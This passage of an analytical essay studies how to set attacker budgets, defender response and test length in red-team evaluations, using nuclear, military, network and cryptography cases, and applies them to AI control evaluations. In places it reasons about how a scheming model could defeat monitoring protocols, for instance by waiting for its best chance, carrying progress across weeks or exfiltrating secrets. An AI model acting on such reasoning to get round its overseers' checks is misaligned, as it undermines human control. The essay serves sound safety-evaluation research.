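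The standard's drafters doubted that the step would work for strong attackers. A note in EN 17640 describes Moderate and High attack potential as "unlikely to be addressable" in a fixed-time scheme, because evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to keep up with such attackers. Yet the drafters intended the method for all three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high). Assurance levels differ from levels of attack potential, so a "high" certificate does not necessarily mean that the product would withstand an attacker with High attack potential.

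### The threat a nuclear plant must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial power plants, calls its description of the expected attacker the design basis threat. The description, whose details are secret, specifies the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, and the largest vehicle bomb they might bring. Each plant must be able to defend against this threat, and the red team in the NRC's mock attacks has to stay within it.

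The design basis threat is deliberately weaker than the worst possible attack. The NRC leaves the government to handle some dangers, including air attacks and attacks by an "enemy of the United States". Its officials traced the second exemption to a 1960s worry that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC revised the threat and issued the new version in April 2003. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes how the NRC made the revision. The NRC's threat assessment staff studied terrorist attacks around the world and asked who had used each weapon or tactic, how often, in what sort of country and against what sort of target. They had little evidence to work from, since most attacks had happened abroad and there was hardly any intelligence about nuclear plants in particular.

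In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and state governments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the inclusion of a violent insider. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. Another weapon would make the plants' existing bullet-resistant shielding obsolete. For the insider, it estimated $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff.

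The staff then reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed several of the weapons it had objected to. They kept the insider and one disputed weapon, the latter because terrorists had used it extensively since the 1970s. The commissioners who head the NRC voted to remove that weapon and another the staff had recommended including. According to the staff, one of the two had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners also reduced the weight each attacker could carry, and they let plants that ran a programme of background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations treat a violent insider as less likely.

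### An attacker the defender can afford

The obvious worry about calibrating the red team to the expected attacker is that evaluators will assume weaker and weaker attackers until the defender can stop that attacker within its budget. The defender would then pass the test, but passing would show little more than that it had spent its budget.

GAO did not go that far. It found the NRC's process generally logical and well defined, but concluded that the way the staff had gathered comments made it look as though they had changed the assumed threat to suit the industry. It also criticised the commissioners for deciding without explicit criteria what a private guard force could reasonably handle. One commissioner told GAO that he had supported including a weapon because the defence against it was affordable. His vote made the assumed attacker stronger, but for a reason unrelated to what terrorists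 were likely to carry.

A comparison with the US Department of Energy, which had its own design basis threat for facilities at risk of similar sabotage, adds to the suspicion. The department's version included several weapons that the NRC's did not, some of which the NRC's staff had considered and dropped while drafting. But the two agencies drew on similar intelligence for the number of attackers and analyzed vehicle bombs similarly. Officials at both said that most bombs in past attacks were smaller than the one in the NRC's final version. The NRC also kept the number of attackers its staff had recommended. The evidence is consistent with a threat that was weakened in some respects, mainly the attacker's weapons, but not with one that the industry simply designed for itself.

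NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defensive measures were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. They said the staff had analysed intelligence and collected comments at the same time because the NRC was in a hurry after 2001, and that in future it would initially keep the two separate. On the missing criteria, they said that detailed rules would reduce the commissioners' discretion, and that the commissioners had explained their votes in writing.

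The industry also had reasons for its position. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that large vehicle bombs were improbable and that the authorities would probably detect one on its way. Some sites lacked the land to keep such a bomb far enough from the plant. The institute also argued that an attacker with the heavier weapons would be an enemy of the United States, and so the government's responsibility. By the institute's count, the plants spent over $1.2 billion on security improvements after September 2001.

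Much of this is reasonable as an argument about who should pay for which defences, but it becomes a problem when it changes the description of the attacker. If a weapon is likely but too expensive to defend against, the plant will fail a test that includes it, and somebody can then decide openly whether to accept the risk. If the regulator removes the weapon first, the plant passes and the result no longer shows that risk. To avoid this, one commissioner proposed adopting the larger vehicle bomb and exempting sites without enough land, which would at least have left a list of the plants that could not cope with it.

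An AI developer is less able than the NRC to resist this pressure. The NRC is separate from the plants it regulates, whereas a developer that runs its own control evaluation may write the threat model, pay for the safeguards and want to release the model. The developer also has even less information about past attackers, and people disagree about what resources a scheming model would have. GAO recommended that the NRC have people outside the threat assessment staff collect industry comments, and that it write down which factors could justify leaving out a threat. A developer could follow both recommendations by having one group set the red team's budget before another group estimates how much it would cost to pass the evaluation.

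## The view that defenders should also prepare, respond and revise

The disagreement so far has been about the attacker's budget, with the defence fixed once the blue team has written it. Real defenders notice and interrupt attacks, repair the weakness afterwards, and watch anyone they have caught more closely. People who hold the third view want evaluations to include this work, arguing that an evaluation without it tests a weaker defence than an attacker would meet in practice.

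The best argument for this view is that a company that caught its own model attempting sabotage would be unlikely to let it keep trying. When a red team succeeds in 20 of 200 attempts in an evaluation, the safeguards have stopped it 180 times, and the red team has carried on after each failure as though nothing had happened.

Responding to failed attempts can make a large difference. Suppose two companies' control evaluations both find that a hostile model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. Each company's model can make up to twenty attempts and needs to succeed only once. If the first company never reacts to failed attempts, its model's chance of succeeding is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of leading the second company to shut its model down, then on each attempt that model has a 10% chance of success, a 45% chance of being shut down and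 a 45% chance of surviving to try again. Its overall chance of succeeding is almost exactly $0.1 / (1 - 0.45)$, or about 18%.

A frozen defence can still react to some extent. A monitoring protocol may include rules for calling a human or cutting off the model's access, and those rules still apply after the protocol is frozen. Freezing only stops people from changing the rules based on what they have seen. An evaluator can therefore let defenders respond during an attack without letting them rewrite the protocol.

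### Whether the guards arrive in time

In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia developed EASI (Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption), a method for evaluating defences at nuclear sites that takes the guards' response into account. *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) explains how to run it on a pocket calculator. The method uses the principle of timely detection, which is that an alarm is useful only if it goes off early enough for the guards to respond in time. Sandia National Labs' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model*, a later version for personal computers, defines the probability of interruption as the chance that the guards arrive before the attackers finish.

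For a site with one sensor, Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, gives a formula that amounts to

$$P(I) = P(D) \times P(C) \times P(T_a > T_r).$$

Here $P(D)$ is the chance that the sensor detects the attackers, and $P(C)$ is the chance that the alarm reaches the guards. $T_a$ is the time the attackers still need when the alarm goes off, and $T_r$ is the time the guards take to arrive. Sasser treats the two times as independent and normally distributed, so their difference is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances.

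Suppose the sensor works 90% of the time and the alarm gets through 95% of the time. The attackers need another 300 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 90, and the guards take 240 seconds, with a standard deviation of 72. On average the guards arrive 60 seconds early. The standard deviation of that margin is $\sqrt{90^2 + 72^2}$, or about 115 seconds, so they arrive in time in about 70% of cases. Multiplying this by 0.9 and 0.95 gives a probability of interruption of about 0.60.

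Now suppose the attackers rehearse until they need only 200 seconds, with a standard deviation of 60. The guards are 40 seconds late on average, and the probability of interruption falls to about 0.29, although nobody has touched the sensors. Even a perfect sensor and a perfect alarm line would raise it only to about 0.33. (Sasser used a quick approximation to the normal curve, which gives 0.61 and 0.28 instead of 0.60 and 0.29.)

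The guards can rehearse too. If they also cut their time by a third, to 160 seconds with a standard deviation of 48, the results are as follows.

| Probability of interruption | Guards unrehearsed (240 s) | Guards rehearsed (160 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers unrehearsed (300 s) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Attackers rehearsed (200 s) | 0.29 | 0.60 |

When both sides rehearse, the probability returns to its original value, because rehearsal shortens every time in the problem by the same factor. An evaluator who lets only the attackers rehearse will report a probability of 0.29. That figure is correct if the guards at the real site never drill, but it understates their protection by half if they drill as hard as the attackers do.

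Sasser's example shows how much can depend on response time. A saboteur climbs a fence, crosses a yard, breaks through a locked door, walks down a corridor and breaks through a second locked door. A camera in the yard has a 30% chance of detecting him, and the sensor on each door has a 97% chance. The guards need four minutes to respond. The probability that they interrupt him is only 0.35, because the alarm on the outer door leaves them 3.6 minutes and the alarm on the inner door leaves them six seconds.

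If the guards arrive in three minutes instead of four, the probability rises to almost 0.9. Bennett and Sasser calculated that improving the camera's chance of detection from 30% to 80%, with the guards still taking four minutes, would raise it only to 0.75. Sasser also suggested a barrier in the corridor that closes when the outer door's alarm goes off. If it delayed the saboteur by one and a half to two minutes, it would help about as much as the faster guards.

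In a control evaluation, $T_a$ would be the time between an alert and the completed harm, and $T_r$ the time until somebody stops the model. A person who takes an hour to look at an alert is little use against software that finishes in a second, unless the protocol holds the model's action until that person has looked, which serves the same purpose as the corridor barrier.

EASI covers only part of a defence. Bennett and Sasser assume that the guards who arrive can at least delay the attackers until more help comes, and they leave the user to supply detection probabilities that suit the expected threat. Rehearsed attackers may be harder to detect as well as quicker, in which case even 0.29 is too high. They might also create a diversion to slow the guards, and the two times would no longer be independent.

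### Repairs that somebody checks

The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), uses a cycle it calls "find-fix-verify". A red team finds weaknesses in a network, the people responsible for the network fix them, and assessors check that the fixes work. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, its account of fiscal year 2018, describes an assessment of a major command that found several weaknesses serious enough to endanger its missions. The command's leaders reported the problem to their superiors themselves and made the repairs a top priority. Within 60 days they had dealt with every weakness the assessors found, and the assessors had verified the work.

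This case supports the third view about as strongly as any could. The first assessment described the network accurately, but the network had changed substantially two months later, so anyone who read only that assessment would have had an outdated description.

It was not typical, though. GAO read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on American weapon systems. In one test, the system's managers had corrected only 1 of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the test team used the same weaknesses to take control again. The managers said they had found a solution but for some reason had not applied it, and they blamed a contractor. In another test, the team exploited ten weaknesses that earlier assessors had reported.

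The Pentagon inspector general's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found that parts of the department did not consistently fix the weaknesses red teams had found. Some had not worked out how a weakness affected their mission or set aside resources for the repair, and some had not passed the red team's report to the people who needed it. Nobody in the department was responsible for making sure repairs happened. When the auditors asked US Southern Command to deal with 41 weaknesses, it sent evidence of work on 19.

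Defenders also often failed to respond during the tests. GAO found that one test team had worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and that operators missed another team that was deliberately noisy. One system's intrusion detector identified the attack, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In EASI's terms, $P(D)$ was high and $P(C)$ was close to zero. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed.

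A developer that wants credit for its defenders' response therefore needs evidence that they respond. The 60-day command had such evidence because the assessors returned to check. A plan for staff to investigate alerts and fix problems promptly is much weaker evidence, since the managers who fixed 1 weakness in 20 also had a plan.

Even a measured improvement in defence can be hard to interpret. DOT&E reported that in 2018 its red teams were finding it harder to break into networks and keep their access. It attributed this partly to better defences and partly to the red teams lacking time to prepare the attacks a real adversary would use. The best teams had more work than they could manage, and experienced members were leaving for better-paid jobs. DOT&E did not say how much of the apparent improvement came from the red teams' lack of preparation time.

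### An exercise with a frozen defence

The DARPA exercise of 2002–2003 on network flooding shows how freezing a defence affects a test. In a flooding attack, many hijacked machines send so much traffic to one victim that its legitimate users cannot get through. According to *Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise*, the exercise combined two defences, COSSACK from the University of Southern California and D-WARD from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the researchers who had built them formed the blue team. Sandia supplied the red team, and BBN Technologies supplied a white team to run the tests and analyse the results.

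To save money, the teams worked in successive phases rather than in rounds. The blue team finished its software, froze it and handed it over with the documentation. The red team studied it, designed attacks and practised them on a small network of its own. It then gave attack scripts to the white team, which ran them. The red team had full knowledge of the system and could use any tools, but it was not allowed to disable the defence software directly or attack the routers. Once testing began, the blue team could not change its software, settings or strategy, because doing so might have invalidated the results already collected.

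The frozen software still reacted to attacks automatically and did well against simple floods. These floods cut legitimate traffic to about 5% of normal on an undefended network, but only to about 80% when the defences were running. In one test, the defences brought the flood under control within ten seconds.

The red team did best by disguising the flood as ordinary two-way traffic. COSSACK detected the attack, but D-WARD, which controlled the response, classified the traffic as good and let it through. In the mildest version, the victim received 54% of its normal legitimate traffic with or without the defences running. Heavier versions cut off 90% or more of the legitimate traffic.

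All the teams thought the defence would have improved rapidly if the blue team could have retuned it after a successful attack. The blue team did improve the design in the following months, and everyone wanted to repeat the exercise, but there wasn't the time or money. The 54% is therefore a fair result for the software as it stood, but it is too low for software that its developers keep maintaining, and nobody measured by how much.

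The arrangement also handicapped the red team. It could not adjust its attacks while they ran, and the teams thought it would have done better with live control, which a real attacker would have. The red team had expected one family of attacks, timed to exploit delays in the defence's reactions, to succeed most of the time, but the defended networks kept 85% to 90% of their normal traffic. It attributed this largely to having practised on a network that differed from the one used in the tests. It is hard to say which side the format favoured overall, partly because the teams kept the results of only one run of each test.

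Letting the blue team revise its defence would have been unfair in a different way. The teams concluded that defenders must freeze their code before the red team studies it, because every later change creates a "moving target" and forces the red team to repeat its research. An evaluator who allows revisions therefore has to give the red team more time after each one.

Revising the protocol also leaves less data on each version. If a red team makes 200 independent attempts against one protocol and all of them fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1.5%. If the blue team revises the protocol after every 20 attempts, the final version is tested only 20 times. Even if all 20 attempts fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 14%.

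### Ready for last year's attack

The US National Security Agency (NSA) runs an annual exercise in which defenders may do nearly everything the DARPA blue team could not. Student teams from military colleges take over a badly managed network, look for hidden problems, rebuild what they can within a notional budget, and then defend the network for four days against a live red team. *Collective Views of the NSA/CSS Cyber Defense Exercise*, by Adams, Gavas and colleagues, describes the 2009 exercise from the colleges' side.

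The red team achieved 21 significant break-ins, fewer than in earlier years. Its most productive method in 2008 had been malicious software, hidden on the students' machines beforehand, that contacted the attackers from inside the network. This method worked much less often in 2009, accounting for seven break-ins. Some colleges had learned to look for the software, and the Air Force Institute of Technology had written scripts that found suspicious programs better than ordinary virus scanners did.

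Another four break-ins came from a flaw in a messaging program that became public only days before the exercise. A patch was available, but four teams had not applied it, and the red team developed a way to exploit the flaw during the exercise. One of the victims was the Air Force Institute, which had prepared well for the previous year's attack. But it had restricted what ordinary accounts could do, so the attackers could do little more than change some users' passwords.

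The Merchant Marine Academy's team of five had a different problem. The students noticed the hidden software making contact, blocked the connection and removed the program responsible, but could not find what had started that program. The connection later came back, and they had to begin again. An evaluator scoring their response would have given them good marks, although they never repaired the fault.

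The students and the networks change from year to year, so the fall in break-ins is only moderate evidence that practice worked. It does fit the DARPA red team's point that if defenders adjust their timing settings to defeat one attack, attackers can observe the new settings and adjust too. The red team wanted developers to build defences that did not need such tuning.

The find-fix-verify cycle has the same weakness if it ends when the assessors confirm that the repairs work. The defender then has the last move, and by the order-of-moves inequality, moving last can only help a side that plays well. In the 60-day case, the assessors confirmed that the command had closed the holes the assessors knew about. To find out how well the repaired network would withstand a new attack, a red team would have to study it afresh, preferably a different team, since the first has already used its best ideas.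 (DOT&E keeps some red teams on a network for longer periods, partly so that they can probe deeper.) The evaluator would then be testing a fixed defence against an informed attacker again, as people who favour a stronger red team recommend, though the defence would probably be better.

### Harm that accumulates and harm that cannot be undone

Response and repair deserve more credit for some harms than for others. Flooding is a favourable case for defenders because the victim loses service only while the flood lasts, so stopping it after ten seconds instead of an hour prevents nearly all the damage.

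Repair is similarly valuable when an attacker has to succeed many times. Suppose a hostile model finds a method that works every time until it is blocked, and tries it twenty times. Each time, the defenders have a 50% chance of noticing the attack and permanently blocking the method. The model then succeeds about twice on average, instead of all twenty times with a fixed defence. If each success wastes a day of the company's computing time, the repairs prevent about 90% of the harm.

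If the first success lets the model send out a secret file, the defenders cannot get the secret back, even if they close the hole an hour later. One of the test teams in GAO's review downloaded 100 gigabytes of data from a weapon system, and no later patch would have recovered it from a real enemy. Sabotage at a nuclear plant is similarly hard to undo, which is why EASI counts guards only if they arrive before the attackers finish.

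Defenders can still reduce irreversible harm by interrupting the attack or by catching the attacker on an earlier, failed attempt. The fall from 88% to 18% in the example at the start of this section came entirely from shutting the model down after failed attempts, and it assumed that the model would keep trying. If the model makes only one attempt, its chance of success is 10% whether or not the company would shut it down afterwards. A scheming model that expects to be shut down after a failure has good reason to wait for its best opportunity, when its chance of success may be higher than the 10% average.

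The result with defences frozen is therefore roughly right when a single quick success is enough to cause the harm, and too pessimistic when harm accumulates. A developer could report both this result and one from a test where defenders can respond, provided that the people who would really handle the alerts take part in that test. Preferably, they would not know when it is coming, since defenders who expect an attack may do better than they would on an ordinary day.

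## Whether more attack time keeps finding new failures

Suppose a red team attacks a monitoring protocol for a week and gets nothing past it. People who want to favour the red team will say a week was too short. People who want to match the expected attacker can accept the result if that attacker would also have a week. If the attacker would have ten weeks, they must either run the red team for ten weeks or estimate the ten-week result from the one-week result. Whether they can make that estimate depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per hour of effort that an attack succeeds, given that none has yet.

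One unsuccessful week doesn't show whether a red team's weekly chance of success will stay the same, fall or rise. Suppose the chance was 5% in the first week (the figures here are invented). If it stays at 5%, the team's chance of succeeding within ten weeks is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If it halves every week because the team is running out of ideas, the ten-week figure is just under 10%. If it rises by five percentage points a week because the team is still learning how the setup works, the ten-week figure is 97%.

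### Thirteen students and a university network

In February 1993, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden let students attack a computer network that other people were using for ordinary work. The network had 22 workstations and a file server, set up as the manufacturer recommended. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, wanted to measure security the way engineers measure a machine's reliability, by recording how failures occur over time. They planned to use the attacker's effort instead of elapsed time, because a week without failures is not evidence of security if nobody attacked the system.

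The attackers were 13 final-year engineering students who worked with computers in their spare time, and each had an ordinary user's account. In seven weeks they sent in 37 reports of attacks and 25 of breaches, almost half of them in the first few days. About two-thirds of their methods were standard ones that the students generally knew beforehand. The most common method worked for all nine students who tried it.

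A graph of these reports would start steeply and then flatten, but this doesn't show that the students had found nearly everything there was to find, because they had also largely stopped trying. Some were surprised and disappointed to get full control of the server so easily, and gave up once they had it. After about five weeks there was so little activity that the organisers announced a closing date to encourage people. Both breaches and hours of work per week fell, and the data could not show which fell faster.

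The students recorded their hours too poorly for that. Some counted only their time at the keyboard, not planning, and many filled in their forms late. It was also unclear how to count computer time. One student's password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on 22 workstations at once, using about 528 machine-hours but far less of the student's own time. Olovsson and colleagues had no way to combine the two into a single measure of effort.

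The Chalmers group later proposed a general pattern. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) divides an attack into a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. Attackers rarely succeed in the learning phase, and *Security intrusion process* (1997), by the same two researchers, attributes any success there to luck. Attackers succeed much more often in the standard phase, but their chance of success drops again in the innovative phase, when they have to think of something new.

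Within the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as they would if the hazard rate were constant. At a constant rate, an attacker who has gone ten hours without a breach is as likely to get one in the next hour as an attacker who got one a minute ago, so a test lasting a few days in this phase would predict the results of a longer one quite well.

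The prediction fails both before and after the standard phase. A test that ends while the red team is still learning will make the defence look too strong. How long the learning takes depends on the attackers. *Security Evaluation of a PC Network based on Intrusion Experiments* (1995) describes another Chalmers experiment, in which the students had little security expertise and hardly knew the system. A two-day test with such a team might mostly measure how quickly they read up on the system. Once the familiar methods run out, a forecast based on the standard phase will predict too many breaches.

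Jonsson and Olovsson called the three phases a hypothesis, and the evidence comes from students attacking systems with well-known holes. If a blue team has already closed such holes, attackers will have a short standard phase or none. Most of a control evaluation against a good protocol might therefore take place in the innovative phase, where the Chalmers model predicts only that success will be less likely.

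### Intrusions on 260,000 computers

A much larger dataset casts doubt on the constant hazard rate. Hannes Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, analysed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. With a constant hazard rate, an exponential distribution would have fitted the data best. Holm found that a log-normal distribution fitted the time between intrusions significantly better than an exponential one, as did a Pareto distribution for the time to a computer's first intrusion.

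With a log-normal distribution, the hazard rate first rises and then falls. With the simplest Pareto distribution, the chance of surviving to time $t$ is $(t_0/t)^\alpha$ for some starting time $t_0$, and the hazard rate is $\alpha/t$, so a computer that has survived twice as long has half the chance of an intrusion in the next hour.

The average hazard rate among computers that have not yet had an intrusion can fall over time even if no computer becomes safer. Suppose half of a company's computers have a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a day and the other half a constant rate of 0.001. The average starts at about 0.05. After sixty days, nearly all the weak computers have had an intrusion, so the remaining computers are almost all strong and their average rate is about 0.0013. Holm also found that the time between intrusions on the same computer tended to shorten as intrusions accumulated, as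 one would expect if some computers were weaker than others.

A developer with one protocol is like someone given one of these computers without being told which kind it is. If the protocol survives sixty days of attack, it is probably a strong one, and the developer can reasonably lower their estimate of its hazard rate, which is a good reason to value a long test. But surviving the attack doesn't make the protocol stronger, and if it is a weak one that got lucky, its hazard rate is still as high as it was at the start.

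Holm's figures are also based on calendar time and on whichever attackers happened to appear, so they do not show what a single determined attacker would achieve with each extra hour. The Chalmers experiments came closer to measuring that, but with far less data.

### A decade of short exercises

The American military has compared short and long attacks on similar networks, though not in a controlled experiment. In its fiscal year 2016 report, DOT&E described red teams that had worked inside the networks of major commands, including Pacific Command and Northern Command, for long periods instead of just during an annual exercise. These teams found serious weaknesses that more than a decade of short exercises had missed.

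Some of the new findings may have come from looser rules rather than the extra time. DOT&E said the short exercises were also less realistic. In 2011, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered commands to include cyberattacks in their major exercises, but the commands still did not treat cyberattacks as a training objective and severely limited what the red teams could do.

Time could still matter a great deal in a way that total hours don't show. A decade of short exercises might add up to more weeks than one long operation, but if each exercise starts from scratch, the red team never gets far past the early steps. DOT&E reported that red teams that had broken into a network often continued with stolen passwords and the network's own tools, which defenders found hard to tell from normal use. Such an attack has several steps, each of which depends on the one before.

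Suppose an attack has three steps, and each takes two weeks on average, with a constant hazard rate. A red team with one week has a 1.4% chance of finishing all three. If twelve red teams get one week each and none can build on another's work, the chance that at least one finishes is 16%. A single team with twelve weeks has a 94% chance.

| Twelve weeks of red-team time | Chance that the attack succeeds |
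|---|---|
| Twelve separate one-week tests | 16% |
| One twelve-week test | 94% |

When an attack takes several steps and progress carries over, its hazard rate rises with time, because a team that has completed two steps is much closer to success than one that has completed none. If twelve separate one-week attempts all fail, the developer has good evidence about attackers who have one week, but rather little about an attacker who has twelve. This matters for control evaluations because a model that works in a company for months might be able to keep its progress from week to week, if its access and records allow that.

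The military evidence from 2018 is harder to interpret, because DOT&E attributed the red teams' greater difficulty that year partly to better defences and partly to too little preparation. One Army red team took part in more than 200 events that year, about four a week, and in a growing number of cases it needed more time to reach its objectives. DOT&E also analysed exercises from 2014 to 2017 and found that defenders had become better at detecting red teams, which supports the explanation that defences had improved.

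A longer test may find few new failures if the defences have improved, but it could find many if the red team has had no time to prepare the attacks that a real adversary would use. The number of failed attacks cannot show which explanation is correct. DOT&E warned that commanders who saw only an incomplete imitation of the threat might become falsely confident.

### Why the failure rate falls as K/t

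Software engineers have studied a closely related question for longer than security researchers have. They want to know how often a program will fail after they have tested it and repaired each fault they found. Their rule of thumb is that a large program needs at least 100,000 hours of testing before it will run for 100,000 hours between failures. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* applies the theory behind this rule to attackers.

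Testers find the easy faults first. After ten minutes they might find one that causes a failure every ten minutes on average, and after half an hour, with some luck, one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. After $t$ hours they have probably found most of the faults that show up much more often than once in $t$ hours, and few of those that show up much less often. In a large program, according to the theory, the failure rate that remains is roughly

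$$E(t) \approx \frac{K}{t},$$

where $K$ depends on how good the program was to begin with.

To derive this, let $\varepsilon$ be the rate at which a single fault causes failures, and let $\rho(\varepsilon)$ describe how many faults have each rate. A fault with rate $\varepsilon$ escapes $t$ hours of testing with probability $e^{-\varepsilon t}$, so the expected failure rate from all the faults that are left is

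$$E(t) = \int \varepsilon\,\rho(\varepsilon)\,e^{-\varepsilon t}\,d\varepsilon.$$

If $\rho(\varepsilon) = K/\varepsilon$, the two factors of $\varepsilon$ cancel and the integral is $K/t$. This choice of $\rho$ means that there are as many faults that take between 10 and 100 hours to find as there are between 100 and 1,000, and so on up the scale. (The formula in the body of Anderson's paper lacks the factor $\varepsilon$, but his appendix includes it.)

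One half of the result, the upper limit on the failure rate, holds for any mix of faults. Let $N$ be the number of faults left. Testers remove faults at the rate $E$, so $N + Et$ changes at the rate $-E + E + t\,dE/dt$, or $t\,dE/dt$. As long as repairs introduce no new faults, the failure rate $E$ never rises, so $N + Et$ never exceeds the initial number of faults, $N_0$, and $E$ is at most $N_0/t$. The failure rate can fall faster than $K/t$, as it will if all the remaining faults are easy to find, but it cannot stay above this limit. In the earlier million-bug example, where every bug was equally hard to find, the limit is so high that the rate stays flat for longer than anyone would test.

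If testers find new faults at a rate of $K/t$, the expected number they find between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ is $K \ln(t_2/t_1)$. Every doubling of the total time therefore yields the same expected number, about $0.69K$. If $K$ is 3, testers can expect about two new faults between hours 50 and 100, two more by hour 200, and another two by hour 400. More testing keeps finding new faults, but each one takes longer to find on average than the last.

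If the faults are independent, the chance of finding nothing new between $t_1$ and $t_2$ is $(t_1/t_2)^K$. After 100 hours of attack by a red team and repair by a blue team, a protocol with $K = 1$ has a 50% chance of getting through the next 100 hours without a new failure, and a 10% chance of getting through the next 900. A developer could use this to extrapolate from a short test that found enough failures to estimate $K$, but not from one that found no failures.

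The repairs are essential because an attacker can keep using the first hole if the blue team leaves every hole open. The greater difficulty of finding a second hole then does little to protect the blue team.

Anderson also works out how access to the source code changes the failure rate. Suppose testers without the code take $\lambda$ times as long to find each fault. If testers with the code work on the program for $t$ hours and an attacker without it then takes over, the attacker encounters a failure rate of only $K/(\lambda t)$. If neither side has the code, $\lambda$ cancels out and the failure rate is $K/t$ again, because the testers have removed fewer faults but the attacker is slower by the same factor.

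A developer should worry more about the reverse of the first case, in which the red team works without the documentation and the real attacker has it. By the same reasoning, the attacker finds new failures at a rate of $\lambda K/t$. If $\lambda$ is 10, a red team's 200 hours have removed only the failures that a better-informed attacker could find in 20 hours. This agrees with the argument for telling the red team how the defence works, and quantifies what is lost by not doing so.

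Anderson's model treats testing as random, but real testers have habits. He notes that one person may test a program until it seems very reliable, and then a second person quickly finds several faults. In the formula, the first tester's $t$ was large for the faults that person tends to notice and close to zero for some others.

### What each new flaw costs

Automated testing directly supports the rule that each doubling of effort finds the same number of flaws. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones crash it. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total.

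The researchers wanted to know how many more flaws a tester would find with more machines. They simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, so an event after 32 minutes on one machine counted as an event after one minute on 32. This assumes that machines can share work without any overhead, which makes large searches look more effective than they would be. This method also means that the results apply equally to a longer search on one machine.

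One set of experiments ran a fuzzer twenty times on each of 25 programs with at least one known vulnerability. Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of vulnerabilities, and a straight-line fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A tester therefore has to multiply the number of machines to find one more flaw in the same time. Finding the same flaws faster takes fewer extra machines by comparison. With 512 machines, the fuzzer would find in under a minute what took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes.

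Böhme and Falk illustrate the cost with an imaginary case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses a hundred times as many for a month and finds five critical ones. After Google has fixed them, an attacker who wants five more needs a hundred times as many machines again, or 250 million. By the same rule, an attacker with only twice Google's 2.5 million machines should expect about 0.75 of a new bug. (Böhme and Falk put this attacker's chance of finding one at about 15%, which would fit if Google's extra machines had found one bug instead of five.)

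If red teams behaved like fuzzers, a developer with a modest budget would benefit. Most of what a four-week test could find would turn up in the first two weeks, and an attacker would need vastly more time than the red team to find much more. A moderate margin would also be less useful than it sounds, because giving the red team twice the time an attacker is expected to have would add only the failures found in one more doubling.

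The experiments also give a reason to be cautious about relying on the curve. Böhme and Falk ran one of the fuzzers on six larger open-source programs and measured how much of each program's code it reached, rather than how many flaws it found. For most of the six, progress was even slower than the straight line. For Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code than eight did. But for libxml2, a library that reads structured documents, progress suddenly sped up. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to 90 days and found two separate phases, each with its own straight line. Nobody had changed the fuzzer, so presumably it had reached a part of the program that it couldn't reach before, though the measurements don't show this.

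The choice of programs also matters. Böhme and Falk left out programs on which the fuzzer stopped making progress within minutes, and they removed the example inputs supplied with many of the others because discovery often stopped almost at once with those inputs. Their curves therefore describe searches that still had more to find. The curves also hold only for the same fuzzer, so they don't cover a person who switches from one approach to another.

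### Eleven years, then an hour

In cryptography, a new idea can break a scheme years after it was proposed. NIST has been running a public competition for encryption methods that could withstand attacks by a quantum computer. One candidate, SIKE, relied on the SIDH scheme, which David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed in 2011. NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round on 5 July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered SIKE's secret keys.

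The Castryck-Decru attack broke the version of SIKE meant for NIST's lowest security level in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. The three stronger versions added little protection, and Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports breaking them in about 2, 8 and 20 hours.

Before that, the best general attack on an ordinary computer needed a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of $p$, a large prime number in the scheme (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*). For the weakest version, $p$ has 434 binary digits, so the attack needed more than $10^{32}$ steps. At a billion steps a second, that would have taken over $10^{16}$ years. Other researchers had found attacks on unusual variants of the scheme and on careless ways of using it, but these did not affect the standard version.

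A graph of progress against SIKE would have been flat for eleven years. The figure of $10^{16}$ years was a good estimate of how long the old attack would take, but it did not measure how long it would take somebody to think of a better one. According to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*, the new attack rests on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, so it did not need new mathematics in the usual sense. The theorem was fourteen years old when Jao and De Feo proposed the scheme, and another eleven years passed before anybody used it this way.

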